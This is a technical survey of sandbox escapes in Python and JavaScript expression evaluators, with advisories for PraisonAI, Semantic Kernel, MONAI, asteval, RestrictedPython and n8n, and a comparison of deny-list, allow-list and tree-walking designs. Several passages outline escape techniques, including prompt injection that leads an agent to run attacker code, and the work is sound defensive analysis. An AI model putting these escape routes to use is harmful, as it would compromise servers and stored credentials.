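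In *Challenge*, Ribbens (2016) asked Python's developers to break a different design, a program that parsed untrusted code before running it and rejected every name or attribute that began with an underscore. This rule blocks the path from a tuple to the list of classes. The first break took about an hour. Ribbens had left `exec` available, and calling it with an empty dictionary made Python insert the full builtins, the same behaviour that defeated Langroid's protection. Less than half an hour later, a second break used the frame of a coroutine, a function that can pause like a generator. Frame attributes do not begin with underscores, and Ribbens had never used the Python version that introduced the one for coroutines.

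Ribbens blocked attributes such as `__globals__` but let code import a short list of modules. Modules are also live objects, and some share state with the host application. Python's `decimal` module, for exact decimal arithmetic, shares its settings with the rest of the program, so untrusted code could change how the host calculated. Stinner found a complete escape through `functools`, which has a helper that copies attributes from one function to another. The helper ran outside the restrictions, so it could copy `__globals__` to an object of Stinner's own, and he used the copy to create a file. Ribbens then cut the list of allowed modules sharply.

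He then defended a much smaller claim, which nobody in the thread disproved. He believed that blocking underscores and frame attributes would be enough if an expression could not use builtins, imports, statements or generator expressions, or define functions. Any object that the application passed in would also need a wrapper to limit what code could do with it.

Stinner objected that even a string brings in about 20,000 lines of C, and that nobody had reviewed them all. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, thought safety depends on what a string's 44 public methods can return, not on the amount of C code behind them. For example, `isdigit` returns only true or false, so the expression gets one of those two values regardless of what the C code can reach. Someone could check all 44 methods and block any that expose more. D'Aprano allowed for one exception, a memory bug in the C code that an attacker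 could exploit to escape, but noted that operating systems have such bugs too.

D'Aprano's argument seems right for a language as small as workflow conditions need. The refund condition consists of two lookups, two comparisons and an `and`, and calls no methods. But it is weak evidence that nobody on a mailing list broke the subset in a few days, and the subset has to stay fixed while Python grows. Python's translation module, `gettext`, for example, checked formulas piece by piece before passing them to `eval`, and the check treated strings as harmless. Then Python added f-strings, which can contain code. D'Aprano (2016) reported in *First security bug related to f-strings* that an attacker could now hide any code from the check, although he blamed the use of `eval` rather than f-strings.

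In 2014 Chris Angelico, a participant in the thread that van Rossum had begun five years earlier, wrote that anyone who starts with all of Python and removes the dangerous parts is bound to miss one. Starting from nothing and adding features avoids that problem, but it is an enormous job if the result has to be a full programming language, which conditions don't need. Stinner told Ribbens that a calculator with its own parser and operators is easy to write and can cap the size of numbers, whereas `2**(2**100)` would still bring down Ribbens's smallest version.

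## Does checking the syntax tree before evaluation close the gap?

Ribbens's rule against underscores relied on reading an expression before running it. Python makes that easy, since its `ast` module turns a string into a syntax tree without executing any of it. For the refund condition, `category == "refund" and confidence >= 0.9`, the tree looks like this:

```
BoolOp (and)
├── Compare (==)
│   ├── Name      category
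│   └── Constant  "refund"
└── Compare (>=)
    ├── Name      confidence
    └── Constant  0.9
```

Each entry is a node with a type. Python has nearly thirty types of expression node, and the refund condition uses four. A dot, as in `ticket.country`, would add an `Attribute` node, indexing with square brackets a `Subscript` node, and a function call a `Call` node. The condition contains none of these three types, all of which are needed to get from an empty tuple to the list of classes.

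An engine can use the tree in three ways:

- A deny-list filter looks for forbidden node types or attribute names, rejects the expression if it finds one, and otherwise passes it to `eval`.
- An allow-list filter passes the expression to `eval` only if every node belongs to a permitted type.
- A tree-walking evaluator never calls `eval`. It goes through the tree and works out the value of each node with its own code.

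### PraisonAI's deny-lists

PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has a tool called `execute_code` that lets an agent run Python. PraisonAI limits the code to a short list of builtins, checks its syntax tree for forbidden attributes, and replaces the builtin `getattr` with a version that rejects any name beginning with an underscore. Advisories from 2026 describe at least five ways around these protections.

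OSV's *PYSEC-2026-484* (2026) describes a flaw in PraisonAI's replacement for `getattr`. The replacement tested for a leading underscore by checking that the name was a string and then calling its `startswith` method. An attacker could pass an instance of a string subclass whose `startswith` always returns `False`. Someone had broken tav's `safelite.py` in much the same way in 2009, with a redefined equality test. Defining a string subclass normally takes a statement, which a condition can't contain. But PraisonAI's permitted builtins included `type`, which creates a class when called with three arguments, and that call is an expression. A checker can avoid the problem by accepting only objects whose type is exactly `str`.

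Three of PraisonAI's own scripts also approved every use of the tool automatically. With those scripts, an indirect prompt injection could trigger the escape without anyone confirming it.

OSV's *GHSA-qf73-2hrx-xprp* (2026) traces another escape to a duplicated deny-list. PraisonAI blocked more than 30 attributes for code that ran inside its own process. The default mode, which starts a separate process, blocked only 11, omitting the attributes that lead from a caught exception through stack frames to the builtins. The replacement `getattr` didn't help, because Python doesn't call `getattr` for attribute access with a dot. PraisonAI also checked for calls to `exec`, but only by name, so an attacker could first store the function under another name. The separate process had the same file and network access as the host, so it offered little protection once code got past these checks.

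The filter described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2898* (2026) checked only `Attribute` nodes. Python's classes have a method that fetches an attribute by name, as `getattr` does, and an attacker could pass the forbidden name to it as a string. The syntax tree represents that string as a `Constant` node, so the filter did not check it.

PraisonAI patched all three flaws, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026) then described an escape that still worked. It started from `__self__`, an attribute missing from the deny-list, through which a builtin function refers to its module. The advisory about exception frames had already recommended rejecting every attribute that begins with an underscore. That rule would have stopped the new escape at its first step, but PraisonAI was still checking attributes against a deny-list.

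PraisonAI also searched string constants for forbidden names, but an attacker could evade this check by assembling a name from fragments at runtime. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61774 · Pypi · Praisonaiagents* (2026) describes an attack that combines this method with format strings to read forbidden attributes. It rates the flaw 6.5 (medium) because the attack exposes data without running commands, and it recommends blocking calls to `format` and `format_map`.

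The flaw closest to a workflow condition is in a different component, the Python script steps that PraisonAI's workflow files can contain. PraisonAI checks each script's syntax tree before running it, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-61438* (2026), the check let through a plain `import os` followed by a call that runs a system command. The attacker only had to get someone to run a malicious file, and didn't have to follow any attributes from object to object.

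| Advisory | Assumption that failed | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34938 | anything that counts as a string behaves like one | 10.0, critical | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 |
| CVE-2026-39888 | a list of 11 attributes is enough for the default mode | 9.9, critical | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 |
| CVE-2026-40158 | a forbidden attribute name can only follow a dot | 8.6, high | praisonai 4.5.128 |
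| PYSEC-2026-463 | a permitted builtin gives access to nothing else | 9.9, critical | praisonai 4.6.40 |
| CVE-2026-61438 | the tree check makes a script step safe to run | 7.0, high (on the newer CVSS 4 scale) | praisonai 4.6.78 |

`execute_code` is harder to sandbox than conditions because it runs whole programs. The escape through exception frames needs a `try` statement and the one through script steps needs an `import` statement, and `eval` accepts neither. The other escapes need only attributes, calls and strings, so a deny-list filter for conditions would have to block them too. OSV's entry on `__self__` calls deny-list sandboxes for Python "fundamentally insecure" and advises running the code in a container or under operating-system restrictions.

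### Checks that missed most of the tree

MONAI, a library for deep learning on medical images, had a different flaw. A MONAI model comes in a bundle with a metadata file, which can give the size of an image as a formula in two variables, `p` and `n`. Before passing the formula to `eval`, MONAI collected all the `Name` nodes in its syntax tree and rejected any name other than those two.

The check applies its allow-list only to name nodes. A formula that starts from a number and follows its attributes contains no such nodes, so the check finds nothing to reject. GCVE's *CWE-95*, a catalogue page for flaws of this kind, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-100842, with high severity and affected versions up to 1.6.0. To exploit it, an attacker would have to alter a bundle's metadata and get someone to run a verification command that isn't part of the default process.

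Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, checked more than names. Microsoft (2026) explains a flaw in the framework, CVE-2026-26030, using an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with the city "Paris". Semantic Kernel inserts the city into a filter, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and passes the filter's text to `eval`. (A lambda is a function written as an expression.) A prompt injection could make the model supply a city value that contains a quotation mark, which would end the string early, and then code.

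To block malicious filter expressions, Semantic Kernel accepted only lambdas, searched the syntax tree for dangerous names and attributes, and ran the filter with empty builtins. Microsoft's researchers bypassed these protections with a valid lambda that contained harmful code. The code started from a tuple, so it didn't need the builtins, and it reached Python's import machinery through names missing from the deny-list. One prompt was enough to open the calculator on the machine running the agent. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) scores the flaw at 10 out of 10. The flaw affects agents whose search tool uses the in-memory store with its default filter.

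Microsoft adds that the check ignored `Subscript` nodes, so an attacker could have put a forbidden name in square brackets. This would work on a dictionary, such as a module's globals, but not on most objects, because square brackets don't read attributes.

Version 1.39.4 fixes the flaw with four layers:

- It permits only listed node types, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literals.
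- It permits calls only to listed functions.
- The only bare name it accepts is the lambda's own parameter, `x` in the hotel example.
- It still refuses a list of dangerous attributes.

The restriction on bare names is close to what MONAI had and would have failed the same way on its own. The advisory that GitLab reproduces recommended that anyone who couldn't upgrade avoid using the in-memory store in production.

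### What an allow-list gives up

Any list a developer writes is likely to be incomplete, but omissions from an allow-list are safer than omissions from a deny-list. If an allow-list lacks a harmless node type, the workflow author gets an error and can report it, whereas a dangerous attribute missing from a deny-list causes no error and may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. An allow-list also protects against additions to Python. F-strings got past the check in `gettext`, but they introduced new node types, so an allow-list of node types written before f-strings existed would have rejected them.

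FlowEngine allows comparisons, `and`, `or`, `not`, `is`, `in`, constants, lists and dotted access to its data. It rejects lambdas, comprehensions, assignments and all function calls, including `len`.

The router in agentloom, another engine that reads workflows from YAML files, allows a slightly wider range of expressions. The agentloom *Workflow YAML Reference* lists comparisons, boolean operators and eight builtins: `len`, `str`, `int`, `float`, `bool`, `abs`, `min` and `max`.

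python-statemachine is a Python library for programs that move between fixed states. Its conditions, which it calls guards, can come from a file. python-statemachine's *Security* explains that the library treats every file as untrusted unless the developer sets `trusted=True`. For an untrusted file it permits comparisons, boolean operators, arithmetic, indexing, literals and attributes that don't begin with an underscore. It refuses calls, apart from one function that tests which state is active. The table applies the three sets of documented rules to conditions that a shop might want.

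| Condition | FlowEngine | agentloom | python-statemachine, untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order.total > 100` | yes | yes | yes |
| `order.price * order.quantity > 100` | no | no | yes |
| `len(order.items) > 3` | no | yes | no |
| `order.country.lower() == "nl"` | no | no | no |

FlowEngine suggests calculating such values in an earlier step and storing the result. For the third condition, that step could store either a flag called `large_order` or a number called `item_count`. The number is better because the condition can then be written as `item_count > 3`, which keeps the threshold in the file, where the finance manager can see it. The flag would move the threshold into program code.

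An allow-list also lets an engine reject a bad condition early. python-statemachine refuses a forbidden expression when it loads the file, whereas with `trusted=True` errors appear only when the condition runs. FlowEngine has a function that checks a condition and returns the reasons for refusing it. A shop could run that check whenever someone edits the workflow, before any ticket arrives.

An expression can make Python run code even if it contains no calls. Reading `order.is_ready` runs a function if the class defines `is_ready` as a property, and comparing two objects runs whatever equality test their classes define. python-statemachine also calls a method of the developer's model if a guard consists only of the method's name. According to its documentation, this is safe because the method is the developer's own. That argument is fair as long as every such method only reads data.

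python-statemachine adopted these rules after an advisory, CVE-2026-47103. Until then it had passed the expressions in one of its file formats to `eval`, so a malicious file could run arbitrary code as soon as the library loaded it.

### Evaluating the tree without eval

An allow-list filter still hands the expression to Python in the end. A tree-walking evaluator doesn't, and for a language as small as the refund condition it is short enough to print in full:

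```python
def run(node, state):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        return state[node.id]
    if isinstance(node, ast.BoolOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.And):
        return all(run(part, state) for part in node.values)
    if isinstance(node, ast.Compare) and len(node.ops) == 1:
        left = run(node.left, state)
        right = run(node.comparators[0], state)
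        if isinstance(node.ops[0], ast.Eq):
            return left == right
        if isinstance(node.ops[0], ast.GtE):
            return left >= right
    raise ValueError("not permitted")
```

The engine parses the condition with `ast.parse(condition, mode="eval")` and passes the `body` of the result to `run`. The function starts at the `and`, calls itself on each comparison, and looks up `category` and `confidence` in the state. It has no code for reading an attribute or calling a function, so an expression that includes either reaches the last line and raises an error, without the need for a list of dangerous names such as `__class__` and `__self__`.

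A real evaluator needs more than this. The ffai library runs prompts in sequence and can attach a condition to each. *Source code for ffai.core.condition_evaluator* (Quinonez, 2025) gives its evaluator in full, which handles twelve node types. The evaluator writes the values into the condition as quoted literals, parses the result, and walks the tree. A condition can call functions from a fixed dictionary, as well as a fixed set of methods for each type of value: 31 for strings, two for lists and three for dictionaries. The string methods don't include `format`, so a condition can't use format strings to read attributes.

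The developer of such an evaluator has to reproduce Python's rules and can easily get one wrong. In Python, `0.5 <= confidence <= 0.9` is true for a confidence of 0.7 and false for 0.2. Quinonez's code makes the first comparison correctly, but then compares its result, instead of the confidence, with 0.9. Since Python treats `True` as 1 and `False` as 0, the condition comes out false for 0.7 and true for 0.2. A workflow that used this condition to send tickets with middling scores to staff would send them the wrong tickets. The short version above refuses chained comparisons, which inconveniences workflow authors but at least produces an error.

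Checking node types doesn't prevent resource exhaustion. A tree-walking evaluator can check operand sizes before each operation, like the calculator that Stinner described to Ribbens, but an engine that uses `eval` can't intervene between operations.

### Flaws in the stronger designs

simpleeval is a small library built as a tree-walking evaluator. The developer chooses which names an expression can use, and simpleeval rejects attributes that begin with an underscore. OSV's *GHSA-44vg-5wv2-h2hg* (2026) describes an escape that doesn't need any. A Python module keeps the modules it imports as ordinary attributes, so if the developer had made `statistics` available for calculating averages, an expression could read the `sys` module from it. An expression could also pass a dangerous function to a permitted function that would call it.

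OSV rates the flaw 9.8 on the older severity scale and 8.7 on the newer one. Version 1.0.5 fixes it and adds a wrapper for developers who need to pass in a module. The flaw depends on what the developer supplies, as with the ticket that was passed in as a client object.

asteval also walks the tree itself, but it supports far more of Python, including functions, exceptions and, by default, numpy, the standard library for numerical arrays. Its advisories describe four quite different failures:

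- asteval's own code for f-strings called Python's `format` method with text that an attacker could influence. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026), the attacker could cause an error on purpose and use the object attached to the error to reach protected attributes. The flaw has a severity of 8.4, and version 1.0.6 fixes it.
- GitLab's *GHSA-vp47-9734-prjw* (2025) reports that code running in asteval could tamper with exposed nodes of the syntax tree and so escape.
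- An expression could raise an exception such as `SystemExit`, which asteval's error handling didn't catch, and so end the application that had called it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55244* (2026) rates this 5.0, since it only interrupts service. Version 1.0.9 fixes it.
- An expression could use numpy to read and write the memory of the process directly. This worked in the default configuration, and GitLab notes that it took no import and no attribute with double underscores.

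In the first of these, asteval withheld `format` from the expression but called the method on its behalf, accidentally doing what the evaluator was supposed to prevent. Each feature in a tree-walking evaluator is ordinary Python code with access to all of Python, so each one needs the same scrutiny as the evaluator as a whole.

RestrictedPython, from the foundation behind the Zope web server, takes a fourth approach. It rewrites the syntax tree so that sensitive operations go through functions the application supplies, then lets Python run the result. For example, it turns `ticket.country` into a call to a function named `_getattr_`, which can block the access. This approach supports much more of the language than a list of node types for conditions would, and two of RestrictedPython's recent flaws came from syntax that Python added over the years.

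The first involves positional-only parameters, which Python 3.8 introduced. RestrictedPython stops code from naming a parameter `_getattr_`, but it didn't check positional-only ones. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) explains that a function could therefore replace the `_getattr_` guard with its own. An allow-list of node types wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Python added these parameters as a new field on an existing node type. The flaw has a severity score of 8.3, and RestrictedPython version 8.3 fixes it.

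The other flaw is in CPython, where a bug in `except*`, a form of exception handling introduced in Python 3.11, let code bypass RestrictedPython entirely. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026) rates its severity 7.9. RestrictedPython 8.0 dropped support for the syntax, which was the only remedy because the library couldn't fix the interpreter. Stinner had warned of this when he gave up on pysandbox.

Format strings have led to three vulnerabilities in RestrictedPython. GCVE's *Restrictedpython* lists an escape through the `format` method in 2023, a leak through the `string` module in 2024, and an escape through that module's `Formatter` class in September 2026. The latest flaw has a severity score of 8.4 and affects only applications that make the module or the class available. RestrictedPython version 8.4 fixes it.

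An application's own choices can also defeat RestrictedPython's protections. Agenta, a platform for developing LLM applications, used RestrictedPython to run scoring code written by users. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* attributes the escape to Agenta's decision to permit numpy. Agenta fixed the flaw in version 0.48.1. The numpy library is also involved in asteval's memory flaw and is on simpleeval's list of modules that lead to `os`, which is reason enough to keep it out of conditions.

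### Which design has failed most often?

The deny-list filter has the most advisories, but most of them come from PraisonAI. The difference disappears if we count projects instead. PraisonAI, Semantic Kernel and MONAI all relied on checks that let unlisted parts of Python through, but simpleeval, asteval and RestrictedPython also had escapes despite their stronger designs.

The flaws differ in what an attacker needed. Semantic Kernel and MONAI could be exploited with an expression made only of literals, attributes and calls, which any Python program can evaluate. The same was true of RestrictedPython's 2023 flaw, since every string has a `format` method that an expression can call. The other flaws in the stronger designs also required a module that the developer had passed in, numpy, f-strings, exceptions, or function definitions. The refund condition uses none of these and calls no methods.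 None of the flaws described above would have worked against an evaluator limited to the condition's four node types and to plain values. For conditions of this size, it probably matters little whether the engine uses an allow-list filter or a tree-walking evaluator, as long as the list stays short. A deny-list filter can't be made safe in a similar way, because it must keep up with every attribute in Python and in the libraries the program has loaded.

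The number of advisories also depends on how many people have looked. One published escape tends to lead to others, and whoever found the `__self__` route had evidently tested it against PraisonAI's earlier patches. Some flaws are missing from the count altogether. According to areca-palm (2025) in *Multiple sandbox escapes in asteval python sandboxing module*, asteval's developers received a report on January 31, 2025, closed the security advisory on February 20 and published a fix the next day. Users who relied on advisories would not have known to upgrade until the finder went public in March.

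## Why did n8n's expression sandbox need one patch after another?

n8n is an open-source workflow platform that companies use to connect models to their email, databases and other business software. Its users can put a JavaScript expression in any field of any step. Between December 2025 and September 2026, researchers kept finding expressions that escaped n8n's sandbox and ran commands on the server. Several of them got past a recent fix by writing the same forbidden operation in another way. n8n's sandbox was a more elaborate version of the checks in PraisonAI and Semantic Kernel, and its history shows that the difficulty isn't peculiar to Python.

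### How n8n ran an expression

In n8n, a shop could write the refund condition as `{{ $json.category === "refund" && $json.confidence >= 0.9 }}`, where `$json` holds the output of the previous step. n8n passes the text between the braces to JavaScript's `Function` constructor, as Nehorai explains in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (2026). The constructor compiles a string into a function, much as Python's `eval` compiles an expression. `eval` rejects statements, but a JavaScript expression can define a function and call it immediately, and that function's body can contain any statement in the language.

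Until mid-2026, n8n by default evaluated expressions in its main process, which runs on Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. That process can also read the key that decrypts every password and access token users have stored in n8n. *n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) reports that code that escaped the sandbox could read this key from an environment variable and decrypt all of them, including credentials for databases, cloud accounts and model providers. An attacker could also change the address to which n8n sends model requests and copy every prompt without disrupting the workflows.

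The objects `process` and `Function` are especially useful to an attacker. `process` is a global Node.js object that describes the running program and gives access to a module for starting other programs. `Function` lets an expression compile code that n8n doesn't check. Hiding the name `Function` isn't enough, since every JavaScript function has a `constructor` property that refers to `Function`, just as every Python value has a reference to its class.

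n8n used several layers to keep expressions away from both:

- It replaced dangerous globals. An expression could use `Math` and `Array`, but not `eval`, `Function` or `require`, and the `process` it saw was a stand-in with details such as the platform.
- It searched the text for `.constructor`.
- It parsed the expression and rewrote the syntax tree. A bare name such as `process` became a lookup in n8n's own data object, which held the stand-in. Ordinary functions got a harmless value for `this`, a keyword that can otherwise refer to the real global object.
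- It compared property names with a deny-list that included `constructor` and `__proto__`. For a name known only at run time, as in `ticket[field]`, it inserted a call to a function that would check the name then.

n8n then turned the tree back into source text and ran it. An expression that got hold of one forbidden object faced no further barrier inside the process.

### A fix that lasted a day

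The first flaw in the series became public on December 19, 2025. *CVE-2025-68613*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), rates it critical and explains the cause only in general terms, stating that n8n had not isolated the execution context well enough from the underlying runtime. Anyone whose account could edit workflows could run code with all the privileges of the n8n process. The patched versions further restricted what expressions could do.

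Two days later Cohen's team at Pillar Security reported a way around the sandbox that combined three gaps. The first was a matter of quotation marks. JavaScript has several ways to read the same property:

```js
ticket.category
ticket['category']
ticket[`category`]
```

n8n checked the first two. The parser gives a string in backticks its own node type, which n8n's property check ignored, so an expression could use a forbidden property by putting its name in backticks. The second gap was a hook in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Node.js. A program can install its own function for formatting error messages, and V8 passes that function the raw stack frames, from which it can get the real global object. Python's tracebacks offer much the same route. The third gap was the arrow function, a shorter way to write a function. Arrow functions take `this` from the surrounding code, and n8n replaced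 `this` only in ordinary functions.

n8n confirmed the report the next day and deployed a fix on December 23, which added a check for strings in backticks. On December 24 Cohen's team got past it with `Object.defineProperty`, a standard JavaScript function that sets a property whose name it receives as an argument. n8n examined names that followed a dot or stood in square brackets, but not the arguments of function calls. PraisonAI's filter had the same weakness.

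The team sent n8n a broader fix on Christmas Day. The flaws became public on February 4, 2026 as CVE-2026-25049. Cohen gives them a severity score of 10.0, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) lists 9.4 on the newer scale. Cohen says version 2.4.0 fixes them, but the official record that Lutra Security reproduces lists every version before 2.5.2 as vulnerable, except a patched release of the older 1.x series. An administrator who stopped at 2.4.0 would have been wise to upgrade again.

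### An old statement and three dots

A week before that disclosure, JFrog researcher Nehorai published CVE-2026-1470, which relies on JavaScript's `with` statement. Inside `with (ticket) { ... }`, a bare `category` means `ticket.category`. JavaScript's documentation discourages `with` because it makes code confusing, but n8n's parser still accepted it.

The `with` statement allowed an expression to read the `constructor` property by its bare name, without a dot or brackets. The text search looked for a dot, and the property check looked for property access in the syntax tree, so both missed a bare name. n8n rejected a bare `constructor` unless the expression had declared a local variable with that name. In that case, n8n treated the name as the local variable, but JavaScript followed the rules of `with` and resolved it to the property, which led to `Function`.

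Cohen's team found the next escape on February 7, three days after the team's first disclosure. Cohen (2026), in *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n*, traces this escape, CVE-2026-27577, to the component that rewrites bare names. The component decided whether to rewrite a name based on the type of the node around it. It had cases for more than 130 types, and it did some rewriting for about 30 of them and left the name alone for the others. It had no case for spread syntax, in which three dots copy the entries of one object into another. Because the component left names alone by default, an expression could use spread syntax to copy the contents of the real `process`.

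n8n had shipped nine security fixes in version 2.4.0, and none of them helped, because all nine strengthened checks that ran after the rewriting. n8n is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that can warn a developer about a missing case, but the type definitions left spread syntax out of the relevant groups and no warning appeared. The patch blocked `process`, `require` and similar names at run time as well. An allow-list of node types would have turned the missing case into an error.

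The July escape came from the same component. While testing the February fix, the security firm Security Joes found that the component's case for arrow functions did nothing. The body of an arrow function can be a single name, as in `() => category`, and the component left that name unchanged. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers combined this gap with `Reflect.get`, a standard function that takes a property name as an argument. `Object.defineProperty` had exposed the sandbox's weakness to such functions seven months earlier. The Hacker News compared the source code before and after the patch and confirmed the arrow-function gap, but not the rest of the exploit chain. The flaw later received the number *CVE-2026-72765* (Rapid7).

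CVE-2026-65591 became public on July 22, the day n8n released the arrow-function fix. It concerns property names that n8n can check only at run time, as in `ticket[field]`. *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that an expression could bypass the function that checks these names, but does not explain how. Security Joes' arrow-function escape still worked on version 2.30.4, which already included the patch for this flaw.

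### Turning the sandbox's own functions against it

Two escapes from September attacked the sandbox's code. n8n used `JSON.stringify`, the standard function for turning data into text, when it wrote the checked tree back out as source. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) explains that an expression could replace this function for the whole process, and the replacement could then insert the attacker's code into source that n8n generated later. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* describes the other escape. n8n sent every property name through a checking function stored where the expression could overwrite it. An expression could define a class with a field of the same name, which replaced the function and let every property name through.

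tav's `safelite.py` fell to a similar attack in 2009. Any sandbox that shares built-in functions with the code it confines has this problem, however complete its list of node types.

| Vulnerability | Public since | Severity | What the defence missed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | December 19, 2025 | critical | not stated; too little isolation from Node.js | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
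| CVE-2026-1470 | January 27, 2026 | 9.9 | the `with` statement | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | February 4, 2026 | 9.4 | strings in backticks; property names passed as arguments | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | February 25, 2026 | 9.4 | spread syntax | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-65591 | July 22, 2026 | 8.9 | a way around the run-time check of property names | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 |
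| CVE-2026-72765 | July 22, 2026 | 8.7 | arrow functions that consist of one name | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |
| CVE-2026-86083 | September 8, 2026 | 7.7 | a built-in function that expressions could replace | 1.123.76, 2.37.7, 2.38.2 |

Exploiting any of the seven flaws requires an account that can create or edit workflows. Small differences in score mean little because the sources use different versions of the scale. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) lists 9.4 on the newer version and 9.9 on the older one for the same flaw.

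n8n's sandbox needed so many patches partly because n8n is popular, and each disclosure led more researchers to examine the same few files. In a post about its disclosure process, n8n treats the growing number of reports as a sign that the process works. That is fair but incomplete, because attention exposes flaws without creating them. JavaScript has many ways to read a property, and the fixes of December 23 and February 25 each dealt with the reported syntax but left a closely related one open.

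### The Python Code node

n8n's Code node lets users write whole programs in JavaScript or Python. n8n also checked the syntax tree of Python programs, and by default it blocked all imports and 22 builtins, including `getattr`, `type` and `object`. Nehorai still escaped the sandbox by exploiting CVE-2026-0863, which JFrog rates 8.5 for severity.

The Python escape begins with a format string. Formatting returns only text, so Nehorai obtained the objects themselves by causing errors. Since Python 3.10, the exception for a missing attribute has carried a reference to the object that lacked it. A placeholder can read a forbidden attribute, then trigger this exception by looking up a nonexistent attribute on the result. The program catches the exception and takes the object from it. By repeating this, Nehorai went from a traceback to a stack frame, then to the builtins and the `os` module. n8n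 fixed the escape in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

The damage from such an escape depends on where the program runs. n8n hands Code node programs to a separate component called a task runner. In internal mode, the runner is a subprocess on the same machine as n8n, so an escape can compromise the whole installation. In external mode, the runner has its own Docker container, and an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the container. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) describes an escape from the JavaScript runner that could let an attacker take over the host in internal mode, the default, or affect other tasks on the same runner in external mode.

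Task runners became the standard way to run the Code node in n8n 2.0, and n8n's *v2.0 breaking changes* suggests external mode for additional security. According to the same document, the runners do not evaluate strings as code, so a convenience function that let Code node programs evaluate n8n expressions stopped working. Expressions in ordinary fields kept working because n8n still evaluated them in its main process. A company that followed the advice and moved its runners into containers was therefore just as exposed to the `with` escape as before.

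### Who could use these flaws

n8n's *Security Advisory* on the sequels to CVE-2025-68613 tells administrators who can't upgrade immediately to let only fully trusted users create and edit workflows, and to harden the server. n8n calls these temporary measures that don't remove the risk. The advice suits a small firm where the two people who edit workflows also look after the server.

It doesn't suit n8n Cloud, where anyone who signs up can be an editor. Cohen's December escape worked there too. After escaping, the researchers could see internal services, including a secrets manager and a private package registry, but the process did not run as root and could not reach the cloud provider's metadata service. Cohen warns that an attacker might have reached other customers' data but doesn't report having read any, so it is unknown how well the separation between customers would have held.

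Even on a company's own server, trusting the editors leaves some risk. An attacker can steal an editor's password, and an editor who imports a shared n8n workflow template from a public collection runs expressions that a stranger wrote.

At least one attack required no n8n account. n8n can publish web forms, and a form with several pages might greet the visitor by name on the second page. In CVE-2026-27493, n8n inserted the submitted name into the page, then searched the finished page for expressions and evaluated those too, so it ran any expression a visitor typed in the name field. Combined with the spread-syntax escape, this let anyone who could open the form run commands on the server. Cohen's team counted more than 50,000 public forms that might be vulnerable. n8n removed the second evaluation, which was a better fix than another sandbox patch because even a sandboxed expression could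 have read data from the workflow.

Attackers have used some of these flaws. According to NVD, CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited on March 11, 2026, and gave federal agencies two weeks to act. In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, Baines points out that on versions from 1.65.0 to 1.121.0, attackers can combine it with CVE-2026-21858, which removes the need to log in. VulnCheck, the security firm that published the article, had seen attacks using CVE-2026-21858 against its decoy servers. It also found over 14,000 internet-facing servers still open to CVE-2025-68613 three months after the patch. Baines infers that attackers were using the two together, since a group scanning the whole internet is unlikely to hold valid accounts. That seems likely, though none of the evidence shows the combination in use.

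There is less evidence of exploitation for the later escapes. CISA's assessment of CVE-2026-27577, dated July 27, 2026, lists no exploitation, and Security Joes had seen no exploitation of the arrow-function flaw when it wrote its report.

### The replacement engine

n8n has since replaced the evaluator that all these expression escapes went through, which it now calls `legacy`. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server now uses an engine called `vm`, which runs expressions in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory and its own global objects. `vm` has been the default since version 2.35.0, and since 1.123.73 in the 1.x series. Version 2.35.0 came out after the July fixes and before September 3, when the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-880)* (2026) was already telling users of that release to update it. An installation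 that upgraded to 2.30.1 because of CVE-2026-65591 and went no further still uses `legacy`, unless its administrator changed the setting.

The new engine also limits resources. By default, an expression fails after five seconds or when its sandbox needs more than 128 MiB of memory. According to the developers' description in Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, n8n has kept the old tree checks as an additional layer, but they are no longer the only thing protecting stored credentials from expressions.

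One flaw in `vm` became public on July 22, before n8n made the engine the default. An isolate still has to get workflow data from the main process. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes how an expression could use access to array elements to obtain a reference to one of the main process's built-in objects, then alter that object's prototype, from which other objects inherit. The reported result was denial of service, which is much less serious than running commands, and n8n has fixed the flaw. The `JSON.stringify` escape in September did not affect `vm`. These early results are encouraging, but the engine has been the default for only a few months, and researchers have had far more practice finding flaws in the old one.

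The old evaluator, `legacy`, is also still the default in the browser, where n8n previews the results of expressions while someone edits a workflow. The September flaw with the replaced checking function let an expression run code in the session of any user who opened the workflow, so one editor could have attacked another, perhaps an administrator. For the editor, n8n strongly recommends `quickjs`, a sandboxed alternative available since version 2.41.0. n8n has deprecated `legacy` on the server and plans to remove it.

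Since version 2.43.0, n8n has had an option, off by default, to evaluate simple expressions without a sandbox. The option covers only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values, and n8n sends everything else to the engine. n8n has also added a test mode that evaluates a sample of simple expressions both ways and reports any differences. This is a sensible precaution because a hand-written evaluator can easily get a comparison wrong.

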